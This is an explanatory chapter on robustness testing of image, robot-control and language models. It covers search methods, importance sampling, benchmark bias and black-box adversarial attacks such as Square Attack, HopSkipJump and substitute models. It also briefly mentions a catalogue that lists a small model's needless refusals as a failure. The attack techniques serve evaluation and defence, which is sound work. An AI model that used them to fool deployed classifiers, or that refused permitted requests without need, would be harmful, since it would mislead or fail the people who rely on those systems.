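Random testing takes many runs when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.00036 for the control software of Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, a tester needs on average about 2,800 random runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

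### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation replaces most of those runs with predictions. The tester first runs the model on a few scattered settings, then fits a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score at untested settings. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives both a predicted score $m(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$ that grows with distance from the tested points. One common rule tests next the settings with the smallest value of

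$$m(x)-\kappa\,s(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the search favours unexplored areas. Suppose that $\kappa=2$ and the surrogate predicts a score of 0.30 ± 0.05 for one blur and 0.40 ± 0.20 for another. The rule gives 0.20 and 0.00, so the tester runs the second blur, which looks safer on average but could easily turn out worse. The tester then refits the surrogate with the new result and applies the rule again.

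The method suits slow or expensive models because it needs few runs. But Gaussian processes work poorly with many settings or many results, so the method is practical for searching over three kinds of damage but not over every pixel. The surrogate also assumes that similar settings give similar scores, so it can miss a narrow failure between two good results.

### Adaptive stress testing

Both methods can return failures that would almost never happen in use. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure instead. It suits systems that run over time, such as a car driving through drifting fog, where each disturbance affects what happens next. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to software that prevents aircraft collisions.

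A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, chooses a disturbance $x$ at each moment, given the current state $s$ of the simulation. Its reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ measures how far the system was from failing (for example, the closest distance between two aircraft), and $p$ is the probability of the disturbance in the real world. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most probable gets the highest total reward. All else being equal, a crash that takes three gusts of wind with probability 0.2 each (0.008 together) scores higher than one that takes a single gust with probability 0.001.

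Lee and colleagues choose the disturbances with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences, runs more simulations from promising branches and completes each run with random disturbances. The search doesn't need access to the simulator's internal workings, but the simulator must restart from the same point, accept a random seed, and report the probability of each step, the distance from failure and whether a failure occurred. An extended version runs an old and a new system side by side and looks for failures that occur only in the new one, which is useful before a software update.

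The method depends on a realistic $p$, which has to come from experts or recorded data. The reward can also mislead the search. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a program rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the method tended to return crashes that no driver could have avoided and to repeat the same types. Failure searches in general tend to settle on one failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

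### Searches on vision-language and robot-control models

*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) tested models that draw boxes around named objects. The search could combine 12 image changes, including blur, noise and fog, with eight changes to the written instruction, such as split words and sound-alikes ("ella font" for "elephant"). It used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best of 50 candidate combinations, then mixes and alters them, for up to 100 generations. The best candidates made the boxes less accurate while changing the image and text as little as possible.

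The table shows how often the search succeeded on pictures of a single object, counting badly placed boxes and empty replies as failures.

| | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures the model handled before any change | 95 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| Failures found, image changes only (%) | 5.3 | 78.1 |
| Failures found, text changes only (%) | 93.7 | 87.5 |
| Failures found, both (%) | 89.5 | 96.9 |

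A tester who searched only image noise would have concluded that Qwen3-VL was very hard to break. The image-only search averaged about 4,500 model runs per picture and still rarely succeeded, but altered instructions broke the model on almost every picture. Each model was tested only on the pictures it had handled at the start, so the two columns are not a fair comparison of the models.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. On driving scenes, combined changes led Kimi-VL to place boxes badly in 10% of cases, but the failure rate rose to 100% when Weissl and colleagues also counted replies in the wrong format. A developer might fix format errors with a better output parser or by retraining the model on the format, but neither would help it locate objects in fog.

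In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated scenes in which robot-control models fail to pick up an object. The scenes varied the object, its position and its orientation, which are ordinary working conditions rather than noise. The program started with scenes as different as possible from those already tested. Once the results included both successes and failures, it trained a surrogate model to predict failure and prioritized scenes that the surrogate predicted would fail. The group repeated each 200-scene search ten times.

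| Model | Failures in random scenes (%) | Failures in varied scenes, no surrogate (%) | Failures with the best surrogate method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA-7B | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

Variety alone barely helped, so nearly all the gain came from predicting failures. For GR00T-N1.6, the search found about 131 failures in 200 runs instead of 71. These failures also covered slightly more of the workspace than those from random testing, so the search had not just repeated one bad scene. OpenVLA-7B failed almost everywhere, so a search was hardly worthwhile.

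### Checking that the correct answer survived

If a perturbation changes the correct answer to a question, a model that responds correctly is marked wrong, and a search for failures collects these cases along with the real ones. Suppose that perturbing 1,000 questions changes the correct answer to 2% of them, and that the model answers those 20 correctly but fails on 5% of the other 980. The test then records 20 false failures and 49 real ones, so 29% of the recorded failures are false even though only 2% of the questions are faulty. The share is higher still if the search keeps returning to faulty questions.

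Limiting the size of the change helps only partly, since a tiny edit such as deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning. Weissl and colleagues therefore showed 144 of their test cases to people, who could draw the boxes or reject the task as unclear. People accepted 60 to 76% of the tasks, depending on the model the search had targeted, and agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. Even when every rejection was counted as a complete miss, people's boxes overlapped the true ones more than the models' boxes did. Many of the failures were therefore real, but the search's raw success rates are too high.

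*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) automates the check with a vision-language model as judge. The judge first compares the altered input with the original and assesses whether the original answer still holds. Only then does it receive the tested model's output and assess whether that is wrong, so the output can't influence the first assessment. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures, and human labels agreed with 88.8 to 94.6% of those it confirmed. Of 1,000 apparent failures, roughly 725 to 773 would therefore be real.

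Showing that a failure needs both an altered picture and an altered text takes more checks. Duan and colleagues run the model on the original pair, on each change alone and on both changes together. They attribute a failure to the combination only if the model gets the first three right and the correct answer is the same in all four. These checks rejected 22.5% of the joint candidates.

Two changes can also cause a failure together without interacting. The margin is the model's log-probability for the right answer minus its log-probability for the wrong answer it gave when both the picture and the text were altered. If the margin is 3 on the original pair and falls to 1 with the altered picture and to 1.5 with the altered text, the losses are 2 and 1.5. Adding them gives a margin of 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5 for both changes, so addition alone explains the failure. Where the models' scores were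 available, only 16.5% of the joint failures went beyond what addition predicted. Testing each change separately can therefore anticipate many joint failures, provided the tests record margins and not just whether the answer was right.

### Suites that grow with the models

A team can add the failures that a search finds to its test suite. People can also write new tests by trying a model, noticing a weakness and writing more questions of the same kind. They are good at judging whether a question is fair, but they work slowly and tend to look where they expect trouble. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) cites both limits as reasons to train a second model to ask the questions, adapting them to the weaknesses of the model under test. *FuzzingRL* (2026) similarly creates many variants of a question and its picture, then uses reinforcement learning to make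 the question generator better at causing errors.

*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a catalogue of a small vision-language model's weaknesses. The developers started the catalogue with known errors. A stronger model then tested the small one in rounds and recorded each weakness with a severity score and the questions that expose it. The stronger model eventually rewrote every starting entry and added new kinds of failure, including needless refusals and nonsensical arithmetic. The catalogue can still miss weaknesses that the two models share, because the stronger model may accept a wrong answer that it would also have given.

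Scores on a growing test suite are hard to compare over time. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tests, and the team adds 100 more that it fails. The next model passes 85 of the old tests and 50 of the new ones. The published score drops from 80% to 67.5%, although the new model is better on both sets of tests. It is fairer to compare both models on the same 200 tests, where the old model scores 40% and the new one 67.5%. Even this comparison favors the new model, because the team chose the added tests based on the old model's failures.

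### From found failures to a failure rate

The abstract of *FATE-VLA* describes the search result for GR00T-N1.6 as a drop in success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, but the robot-control model stayed the same and only the choice of scenes changed. The share of failures among search results depends on how strongly the search concentrates on regions where the model often fails, so it is a poor guide to how often a user will see a failure. A search that finds no failures doesn't give a rate either, because the rule that $n$ passes limit the failure rate to about $3/n$ holds only for random draws from deployment.

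Importance sampling can recover the rate if the tester knows how probable each test was, both in the search and in deployment. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the tester draws perturbation $x$ and $p(x)$ its probability in deployment. With $N$ draws, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i\text{ fails}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure in a region that the search visited too often gets a small weight.

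Suppose a search has shown that a camera system fails when heavy grain and long blur occur together, which happens in 0.1% of deployment. The tester draws 500 perturbations from that region and 500 from everywhere else, following the deployment mix within each part. All of the first 500 fail and none of the others do, so half of the samples are failures. But the region supplied 50% of the draws and makes up only 0.1% of deployment, so each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is

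$$\frac{500\times0.002}{1000}=0.001=0.1\%$$

If all 1,000 draws had come from the region and half had failed, the region would have contributed only 0.05%. So the tester needs to know where the model passes as well as where it fails.

Sampling this way can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If each draw had a 50% chance of coming from the region, the standard error would be about 0.003 percentage points. Plain random testing would need about a million runs for the same precision, and with 1,000 runs it would have a 37% chance of finding no failures.

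That small error holds only if there are no failures elsewhere, which 500 passes can't establish. At 95% confidence, the model could still fail on up to 0.6% of the remaining inputs, which would bring the true total to about 0.7%. Each draw from outside the region has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so a single failure there would have raised the estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%. Corso and colleagues state the general condition in their survey, which is that the tester must have some chance of drawing every perturbation that can cause a failure. According to *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025), when failures form several separate groups, the method can miss the less likely ones and give a biased estimate.

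The estimate of the deployment share can also be imprecise. If the 0.1% comes from finding two such pictures in a random sample of 2,000 from the logs, the true share could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.36%, and the estimated failure rate is just as uncertain.

$q$ is also unknown in most searches, because an evolutionary algorithm or a surrogate picks each test in response to earlier ones. The usual solution is to turn the results into a distribution and draw fresh tests from it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for language models that rarely make mistakes. It draws a batch of questions, shifts the distribution towards those the model got wrong, and repeats. It also mixes in draws from the original distribution. If these make up 10% of the total, no weight can exceed 10, so one surprising failure can less easily dominate the estimate. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance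 Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) reduces the number of runs further by using the same runs to train the surrogate and estimate the failure rate.

### ImageNet-A and tests chosen against one model

Comparing models on a set of tests that one of them failed is also biased against that model. Suppose two equally good models each misclassify 200 of 1,000 pictures, and 120 of those errors are the same. On a test made of the first model's 200 errors, the first model would score 0% and the second would score 40%. A test made of the second model's errors would reverse the scores.

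ImageNet-A is a real test of this kind. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs from public websites and deleted every one for which either of two ResNet-50 classifiers chose the correct class or gave it more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one mistake, such as confusing a Persian cat with a lynx, could appear, and picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, the ResNet-50 filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes reduced them to 1,452, and the manual selection left 80. The full set has 7,500 pictures, and they estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

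The pictures were also hard for models that had not been used to select them. DenseNet-121, another standard network, classified about 2% of them correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that image classifiers share weaknesses, such as relying on the background instead of the object.

Taori and colleagues tested many more models and found that the relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-A bends sharply at ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Models below that level scored close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5%, since it has 200 classes). Above it, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so a two-point gain on ImageNet could look like a 16-point gain in robustness. On natural shifts whose images had not been selected to make a model fail, accuracy dropped less at first, but later models recovered the lost accuracy much more slowly.

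The two groups' findings are compatible, since weaker models made most of the same mistakes as ResNet-50 and stronger ones soon stopped making them. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a newer image model, still lists ImageNet-A among the hard tests. But neither the near-zero scores nor the rapid gains measure how robustness changed on ordinary photographs.

Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language. The questions in SWAG, a test of common sense, had been filtered to be hard for existing models. When the test came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%.

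### A frozen set beside the search

A team that searches for failures usually retrains the model on them, and those failures are then no longer a fair test. Suppose the warehouse team finds 300 failures caused by glare and adds similar pictures to the training data, and the retrained model then reads 280 of the 300 correctly. The model may have learned to handle glare, or only the angles that the search found. It may also have become worse at reading parcels in low light. Searching again doesn't show which of these happened, because the second search adapts to the new model and produces different tests.

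The team therefore needs a second, withheld set of tests, chosen before the search begins. Part of it should be a random sample of logged inputs, which gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy in use. The rest should be the suite's withheld clusters, which the search must not use. If the repaired model handles the 280 old failures but does no better on glare in the withheld set, the repair was too narrow.

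The frozen set can't replace the search. A random sample of 2,000 inputs has a 14% chance of missing a region that makes up 0.1% of deployment inputs, and if it includes any from that region, it will probably include only one or two. The search can produce hundreds of examples from the same region, enough to diagnose the fault and test a repair.

Like any withheld test set, a frozen set becomes less reliable as the team responds to its scores, and real conditions may stop matching the old sample. The team should draw a new set from time to time and run the old and current models once on each set. If both models score lower on the new set, conditions have probably become harder. If only the current model does, the team has probably tuned it to the old set.

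## Evaluating models without access to gradients

A search over blur length and brightness needs only the model's answers, which are all that many buyers of hosted models can get. The provider keeps the weights private, so the tester sends inputs and receives a label, some text or a few scores. This query access is enough for most of the tests described so far. However, testers normally use gradients to find the worst of all the tiny changes that someone could make to an input, and this is much harder with query access alone.

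### What a gradient adds

Take a picture $x$ made up of $d$ numbers, one for each pixel and colour, and let $F(x)$ be the model's margin, the probability of the right label minus the highest probability of any wrong one. The gradient is the list of slopes

$$\nabla F(x)=\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

Each slope is the rate at which the margin changes when one number changes and the rest stay the same. Anyone with the weights can calculate all the slopes at once by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network and takes about as long as a few ordinary runs.

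A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose that every slope is 0.001 in size and that the tester may change each number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model is roughly linear over such small changes, moving every number in its harmful direction lowers the margin by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5, which is enough to turn a confident right answer into a wrong one. If each number instead moves in a random direction, the effects nearly cancel and the margin typically moves by only 0.004. A model can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail under a chosen pattern of the same strength.

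The standard gradient method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps. At each step, it shifts every input value slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and recalculates the gradient.

Other tests work well without gradients. Measuring average accuracy on a perturbation suite takes one query per altered input. Trying 36 rotation angles with 10 blur lengths takes 360 queries per picture, and Bayesian optimisation can reduce that. A full grid needs many more queries as settings are added, since six settings with ten levels each make a million combinations. Trying two values for every number in the picture would take $2^{150{,}528}$ queries. Fog, blur and compression have only a few settings each, so a tester interested in ordinary noise rarely needs a gradient. The worst case over every pixel matters mainly when someone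 might tamper with the inputs.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

The simplest estimate changes one number at a time by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{F(x+he_i)-F(x)}{h}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. This takes one query for the original picture and one for each number, or 150,529 in all. A two-sided version, which also tries $x-he_i$, is more accurate but takes about twice as many. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, calculate that it needs 536,406 queries for one gradient on a 299 by 299 picture. At 20 milliseconds per query, that is three hours for a single step of the search. Their method therefore updates a small batch of pixels at a time and gives priority to the important ones.

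A cheaper estimate changes all the numbers together. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, draw $n$ random directions $u_i$ from a normal distribution and query the model a short distance $\sigma$ either way along each:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

The formula gives more weight to directions that change the output more. With 25 directions it takes 50 queries, but the estimate is very noisy. For a nearly linear model with $d$ input numbers, the cosine of the angle between the true gradient and an estimate from $n$ directions is about $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With 25 directions and 150,528 input numbers, the cosine is only 0.013. A step along this estimate still tends to lower the margin, about five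 times as fast as a step along one random direction with the right sign, so an attack can take many inaccurate steps instead of a few accurate ones. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take about 100,000 queries, which is not much less than finite differences need.

Ilyas and colleagues also adapted the method to services that return less information. If the service gives only a label, they query many slightly altered copies of a picture and use the share that receive a given label in place of that label's probability. Each estimated score therefore takes many queries.

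### Searches based on scores or labels

A search can also work without estimating gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, each with the largest allowed change. It then repeatedly recolours a square at a random position, queries the model, and keeps the new version if the margin has fallen. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

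The table compares the two methods on ImageNet classifiers. Both could change each number by up to 0.05.

| Method and classifier | What the model returns | Goal | Success (%) | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions, Inception v3 | all probabilities | one chosen wrong class | 99.2 | 11,550 |
| Random directions, Inception v3 | top label and its probability | one chosen wrong class | 93.6 | 49,624 |
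| Random directions, Inception v3 | top label only | one chosen wrong class | 90 | 2.7 million |
| Squares, Inception v3 | all scores | any wrong class | 99.7 | 24 |
| Squares, ResNet-50 | all scores | any wrong class | 100 | 11 |

The first three rows show how much harder testing becomes with each loss of information. The drop from 11,550 to 24 overstates progress, because steering a model to one chosen class out of 1,000 is much harder than causing any error. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveyed 20 methods and explained when results from different papers can be compared, since many papers differ in what they assume the tester can see and change.

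Average query counts can mislead without failure rates, even when the methods are tested on the same model with the same goal. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran another test on ResNet-50 that limited the Euclidean length of the whole change. Their method averaged 616 queries and a rival, SimBA, averaged 582, but these averages cover only the successful searches. SimBA failed on 12.7% of the pictures, compared with 0.7% for their method. On pictures where every method succeeded, their method averaged 287 queries and SimBA averaged 563.

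The shape of the changes also affects how many queries the search needs. When the researchers scattered the altered pixels at random instead of grouping them into squares, the average number of queries in the first test rose from 73 to 339. They attribute this to the filters in convolutional networks, which process small square patches. A search tuned to one kind of network may be weak against another.

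Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe a more economical approach for labels alone. The search begins with a picture that the model already gets wrong and blends it with the original. Repeated halving then finds the boundary where the answer changes, and ten queries narrow its position to about a thousandth of the starting distance. At the boundary, a label is informative, because small random steps land on either side. Let $\phi$ be 1 for a wrong answer and −1 for a right one. The average

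$$\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

over $B$ steps of length $\delta$ then estimates the direction in which wrong answers lie. The search moves that way, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original, and repeats. The output is a distance, the smallest change found that causes an error, which tells a tester more than a pass or fail at one strength. Mahmood and Rathbun report that a later label-only method, SurFree, can find an error in 500 queries or fewer.

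### Substitute models

A tester can instead train a second model to imitate the first, use the copy's exact gradients to alter pictures, and try those pictures on the original. The method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) trains the copy on artificial inputs, which it labels by querying the original. Classifiers that the researchers had set up in their own hosting accounts misclassified 84.24% of the altered inputs at MetaMind, 96.19% at Amazon and 88.94% at Google.

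A high transfer rate proves that the target has failures, but a low rate is only weak evidence that it is robust, because the copy may have different weaknesses. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that lost almost no accuracy on pictures made to fool a similar network, although a search run directly on the model lowered its accuracy to 0%.

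### When a failed search means a weak search

Average accuracy on a random test set may be too high or too low by chance. If the noise hasn't changed the correct answer and the model answers consistently, a search for the worst case can miss failures but can't report false ones, so the accuracy left after the search is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Wang and colleagues contrast this with formal verification, which gives a lower limit on robustness. But formal verification usually needs the model's weights, so a tester with only query access can seldom use it.

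The measured value can be very far from the true one. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained against small changes to every pixel. In this test, they limited the Euclidean length of the change to 2.5. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after each search.

| Search | Uses the model's gradients | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | no | 94.9 |
| SimBA | no | 75.8 |
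| Projected gradient descent, 1 start | yes | 69.2 |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 starts | yes | 36.0 |
| Bandits | no | 32.4 |
| Squares | no | 2.4 |

A tester who ran only SignHunter would have called this network very robust. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, so under this limit each of the 784 pixels can change by only 0.09. The network withstood these small changes, but not larger ones concentrated in a few places.

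Gradient descent failed here because of gradient masking, which also made gradients useless in Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists three causes. A step such as rounding may leave no usable slope, random processing may change the gradient on every run, and very deep calculations may make the gradient vanish or explode. The paper examined nine published methods for making networks robust and found that seven relied on such effects. Better searches defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

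Masking also affects testers who never see a gradient. If a service rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels, changing a pixel by a tenth of a level usually leaves the rounded picture the same. The estimated slope is then zero, and the model looks perfectly stable. Larger steps or a method like the square search avoid this problem. Uesato and colleagues retested several published defences using random-direction estimates with finite steps. The measured accuracy of one defence, which cleaned the picture before classifying it, fell from 75% to 0%. A network trained directly on adversarial examples stayed at about 47%, so some of the published robustness was real.

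Athalye and colleagues also give five warning signs of masking. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) checks one network trained on CIFAR-10 for all five.

| Check | Accuracy left (%) | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of gradient descent, then 40 steps | 76.81, then 44.83 | one step does more harm |
| Pictures from another network, then direct search | 70.13, then 44.83 | transferred pictures do more harm |
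| No effective limit on the change | 0 | some accuracy remains |
| 100,000 random changes to each surviving picture | no new failures | random changes find failures |
| Limit of 8, 16, 32 and 64 out of 255 | 44.83, 26.59, 14.66, 8.12 | accuracy hardly falls |

The network passed all five checks, but its measured accuracy of 44.83% was still too high, because AutoAttack, a group of searches that includes the square method, lowered it to 39.43%. The checks can expose a badly failing search, but they don't show that a search has found every input that fools the network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) accordingly treats gradient masking as a matter of degree.

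Another common check is to give the attack more steps. In *MemLoss* (2025), going from 40 steps to 200 lowered a network's accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.13%, which the paper takes as a sign that the attack was near its full strength. That inference is reasonable alongside other methods, and *MemLoss* also uses AutoAttack. But a plateau is weak evidence by itself, because extra steps don't help an attack when the gradient is zero.

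A tester with query access learns more by varying the search method. They can run one search that estimates gradients, one that changes square patches of the picture and one that uses only the predicted labels, then count the model as failing on a picture if any search succeeds. *BlackboxBench* (2023) implements 29 query-based methods. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends at least ten random starting points and warns that a search's settings can change its success rate by orders of magnitude. A report should therefore give the methods, settings, number of starts and query limit along with the accuracy.

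### Estimating how often an answer changes

For ordinary noise, the frequency of harmful changes matters more than whether one exists somewhere. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, estimate this frequency from queries alone. The tester describes the likely disturbances $x'$ of an input $x$ by a probability density $p_x$. The chance that a disturbance changes the prediction of model $f$ is then

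$$P=\int \mathbf 1\big[f(x+x')\neq f(x)\big]\,p_x(x')\,dx'$$

where $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the prediction changes and 0 otherwise. The Monte Carlo method estimates this integral by drawing many disturbances at random, running the model on each and counting the changes. It works on any classifier and needs no correct labels. An insurer, for example, could check whether small errors in an applicant's data would have reversed a rejection.

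Scher and Trügler show that the distance to the nearest failure can't replace the probability that noise changes the model's answer. An input that is close to the decision boundary in only a few directions can have the same probability of a changed answer as an input further from a boundary that curves around it. In their experiments, the two measures ranked inputs differently.

In their most realistic example, a model predicts fog at Graz airport in Austria from ten weather variables. The weather data include ten alternative versions of each hour, and the spread among them shows how uncertain the inputs are. When the inputs were varied within that uncertainty, most predictions hardly ever changed, and none had more than a 50% chance of changing. But ten versions give only a rough estimate of the spread. They can't show variation in every direction across ten variables, so the simulated disturbances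 leave at least one direction untested.

The two researchers checked the precision of their estimates by repeating the whole calculation 20 times. A margin of error can also be calculated from a single run, using an exact binomial interval called the Clopper–Pearson interval. If $k$ of $N$ independent draws change the answer, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the value of $P$ at which $k$ or fewer changes would have a 2.5% probability, and the lower limit is the value at which $k$ or more would. For 12 changes in 400 draws, the estimate is 3% and the interval is 1.6% to 5.2%.

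All 400 draws here use the same input, so the interval applies only to that input. To estimate the rate for a whole deployment, the tester should draw a new input and a new disturbance each time.

Scher and Trügler restrict their method to inputs with few dimensions, because no practical number of samples can explore the surroundings of a point in a space with thousands. However, the width of the binomial interval depends on $k$ and $N$, not on the number of dimensions, so 400 foggy pictures give as precise a rate as 400 sets of weather readings. The difficulty with pictures is describing realistic disturbances of 150,528 numbers. If the description is wrong, the rate will be precise but won't apply to real disturbances. Sampling also can't rule out a rare harmful pattern, even when it estimates the average rate precisely.

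### Randomised smoothing

Random sampling can give a guarantee about the worst case if the tester is willing to change the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard result in 2019. They build a smoothed model that adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p_A>0.5$ under the noise, the smoothed model gives the same label for every change whose Euclidean length is less than

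$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius $R$ is 0.32.

The tester doesn't know $p_A$ and has to use a lower confidence limit from sampling, which caps the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/1000}$, or 0.993, and the radius is 0.62. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius rises only to 0.95.

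A radius of 0.32 is also small. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, it allows each colour value to change by about a fifth of one brightness level out of 255. Light haze that brightens every pixel by ten levels is a change of length about 15, nearly fifty times the radius. Smoothing therefore protects against slight tampering but gives almost no protection against weather.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed model. The original classifier may give a different label after a tiny change to the input, even inside the radius. If a provider answers each request with a single run of the original classifier, an outside tester's certificate applies to none of the answers customers receive. The guarantee also ensures only that the smoothed model's label stays the same within the radius, and that label may be wrong.

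### Paired tests for language models

A language model may return only text, and the distance between two sentences has no natural unit. Recent robustness tests therefore usually compare a model's answers to the same questions with and without a perturbation. Hu and colleagues make this comparison in HIVE, their 2026 suite of typing and dictation errors, and their statistical method requires only a record of which answers were right.

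McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result changed. If the perturbation had no effect, a change from right to wrong would be as likely as one from wrong to right. Suppose that typos turn 24 of 200 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, a net loss of 7 percentage points. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven among the 34 changes would be about 0.017, according to the mid-p version of the test, which Hu and colleagues chose.

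A suite with many perturbations will produce some small probabilities by chance, so they also apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With 20 perturbations, the smallest probability must be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, to count as significant at the 5% level. The typo result would miss this threshold, so the tester would need to use more questions. For models that rarely fail, the importance sampling in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* can estimate the error rate with fewer queries than plain random sampling.

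### Answers that change by themselves

As a control, Hu and colleagues also scored the same unperturbed questions twice, and 7.5% of the answers flipped even though the models always chose the most likely next token. The researchers attribute the flips to how the software batches questions and to tiny differences in the order of arithmetic operations. They ran open models on their own machines. Users of a hosted model have less control over such details, so they have even more reason to measure the variation.

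In the typo example, 34 of 200 answers changed, or 17%. If 7.5% would change even without typos, the typos account for only about 9.5 points, plus or minus roughly 6 at 95% confidence. The net loss of accuracy is less misleading because random changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right tend to cancel, but they still make it less precise.

Random variation between runs is a bigger problem for worst-case scores. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering a question wrongly on any run, and a tester asks it in 11 wordings that make no difference to the model. The chance of at least one wrong answer is $1-0.95^{11}$, or 43%, so the "worst wording" score would be 57%. A fair control would be the worst of 11 answers to the original wording.

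Long searches face the same danger. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) notes that a classifier with built-in randomness will probably reject an unaltered picture at least once if the tester submits it often enough. The paper prevents this by fixing the random numbers during each series of searches. An outside tester usually can't do that, but can rerun both the original input and each failure the search finds, say 20 times each. If the perturbed input fails 18 times out of 20 and the original fails once, the failure is real.

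### Hidden processing, updates and cost

A hosted service may alter an input before the model receives it. If it shrinks a picture from 1,024 pixels across to 224, a motion blur of 12 pixels becomes one of less than three, and fine static may largely disappear. The test then measures the whole service, which is what a customer needs to know, but the noise that reaches the model no longer matches the labeled severity. An update that changes only the resizing could also change the result. Testers can look for hidden resizing by sending the same picture at several sizes and comparing the scores. They should also save the exact files they sent.

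Providers may replace a model without notice. If a tester runs all the clean questions on Monday and the perturbed ones on Friday, an update on Wednesday would look like an effect of the noise. Mixing clean and perturbed queries in random order spreads the effect of any update over both. The tester can also detect updates by sending a fixed set of unaltered questions at the start and end of each session. With 500 such questions and HIVE's normal flip rate of 7.5%, about 38 answers should change between sessions. More than about 50 changes would suggest something beyond ordinary variation. Because HIVE's figure comes from other models, the tester should measure the normal flip rate on the service being tested.

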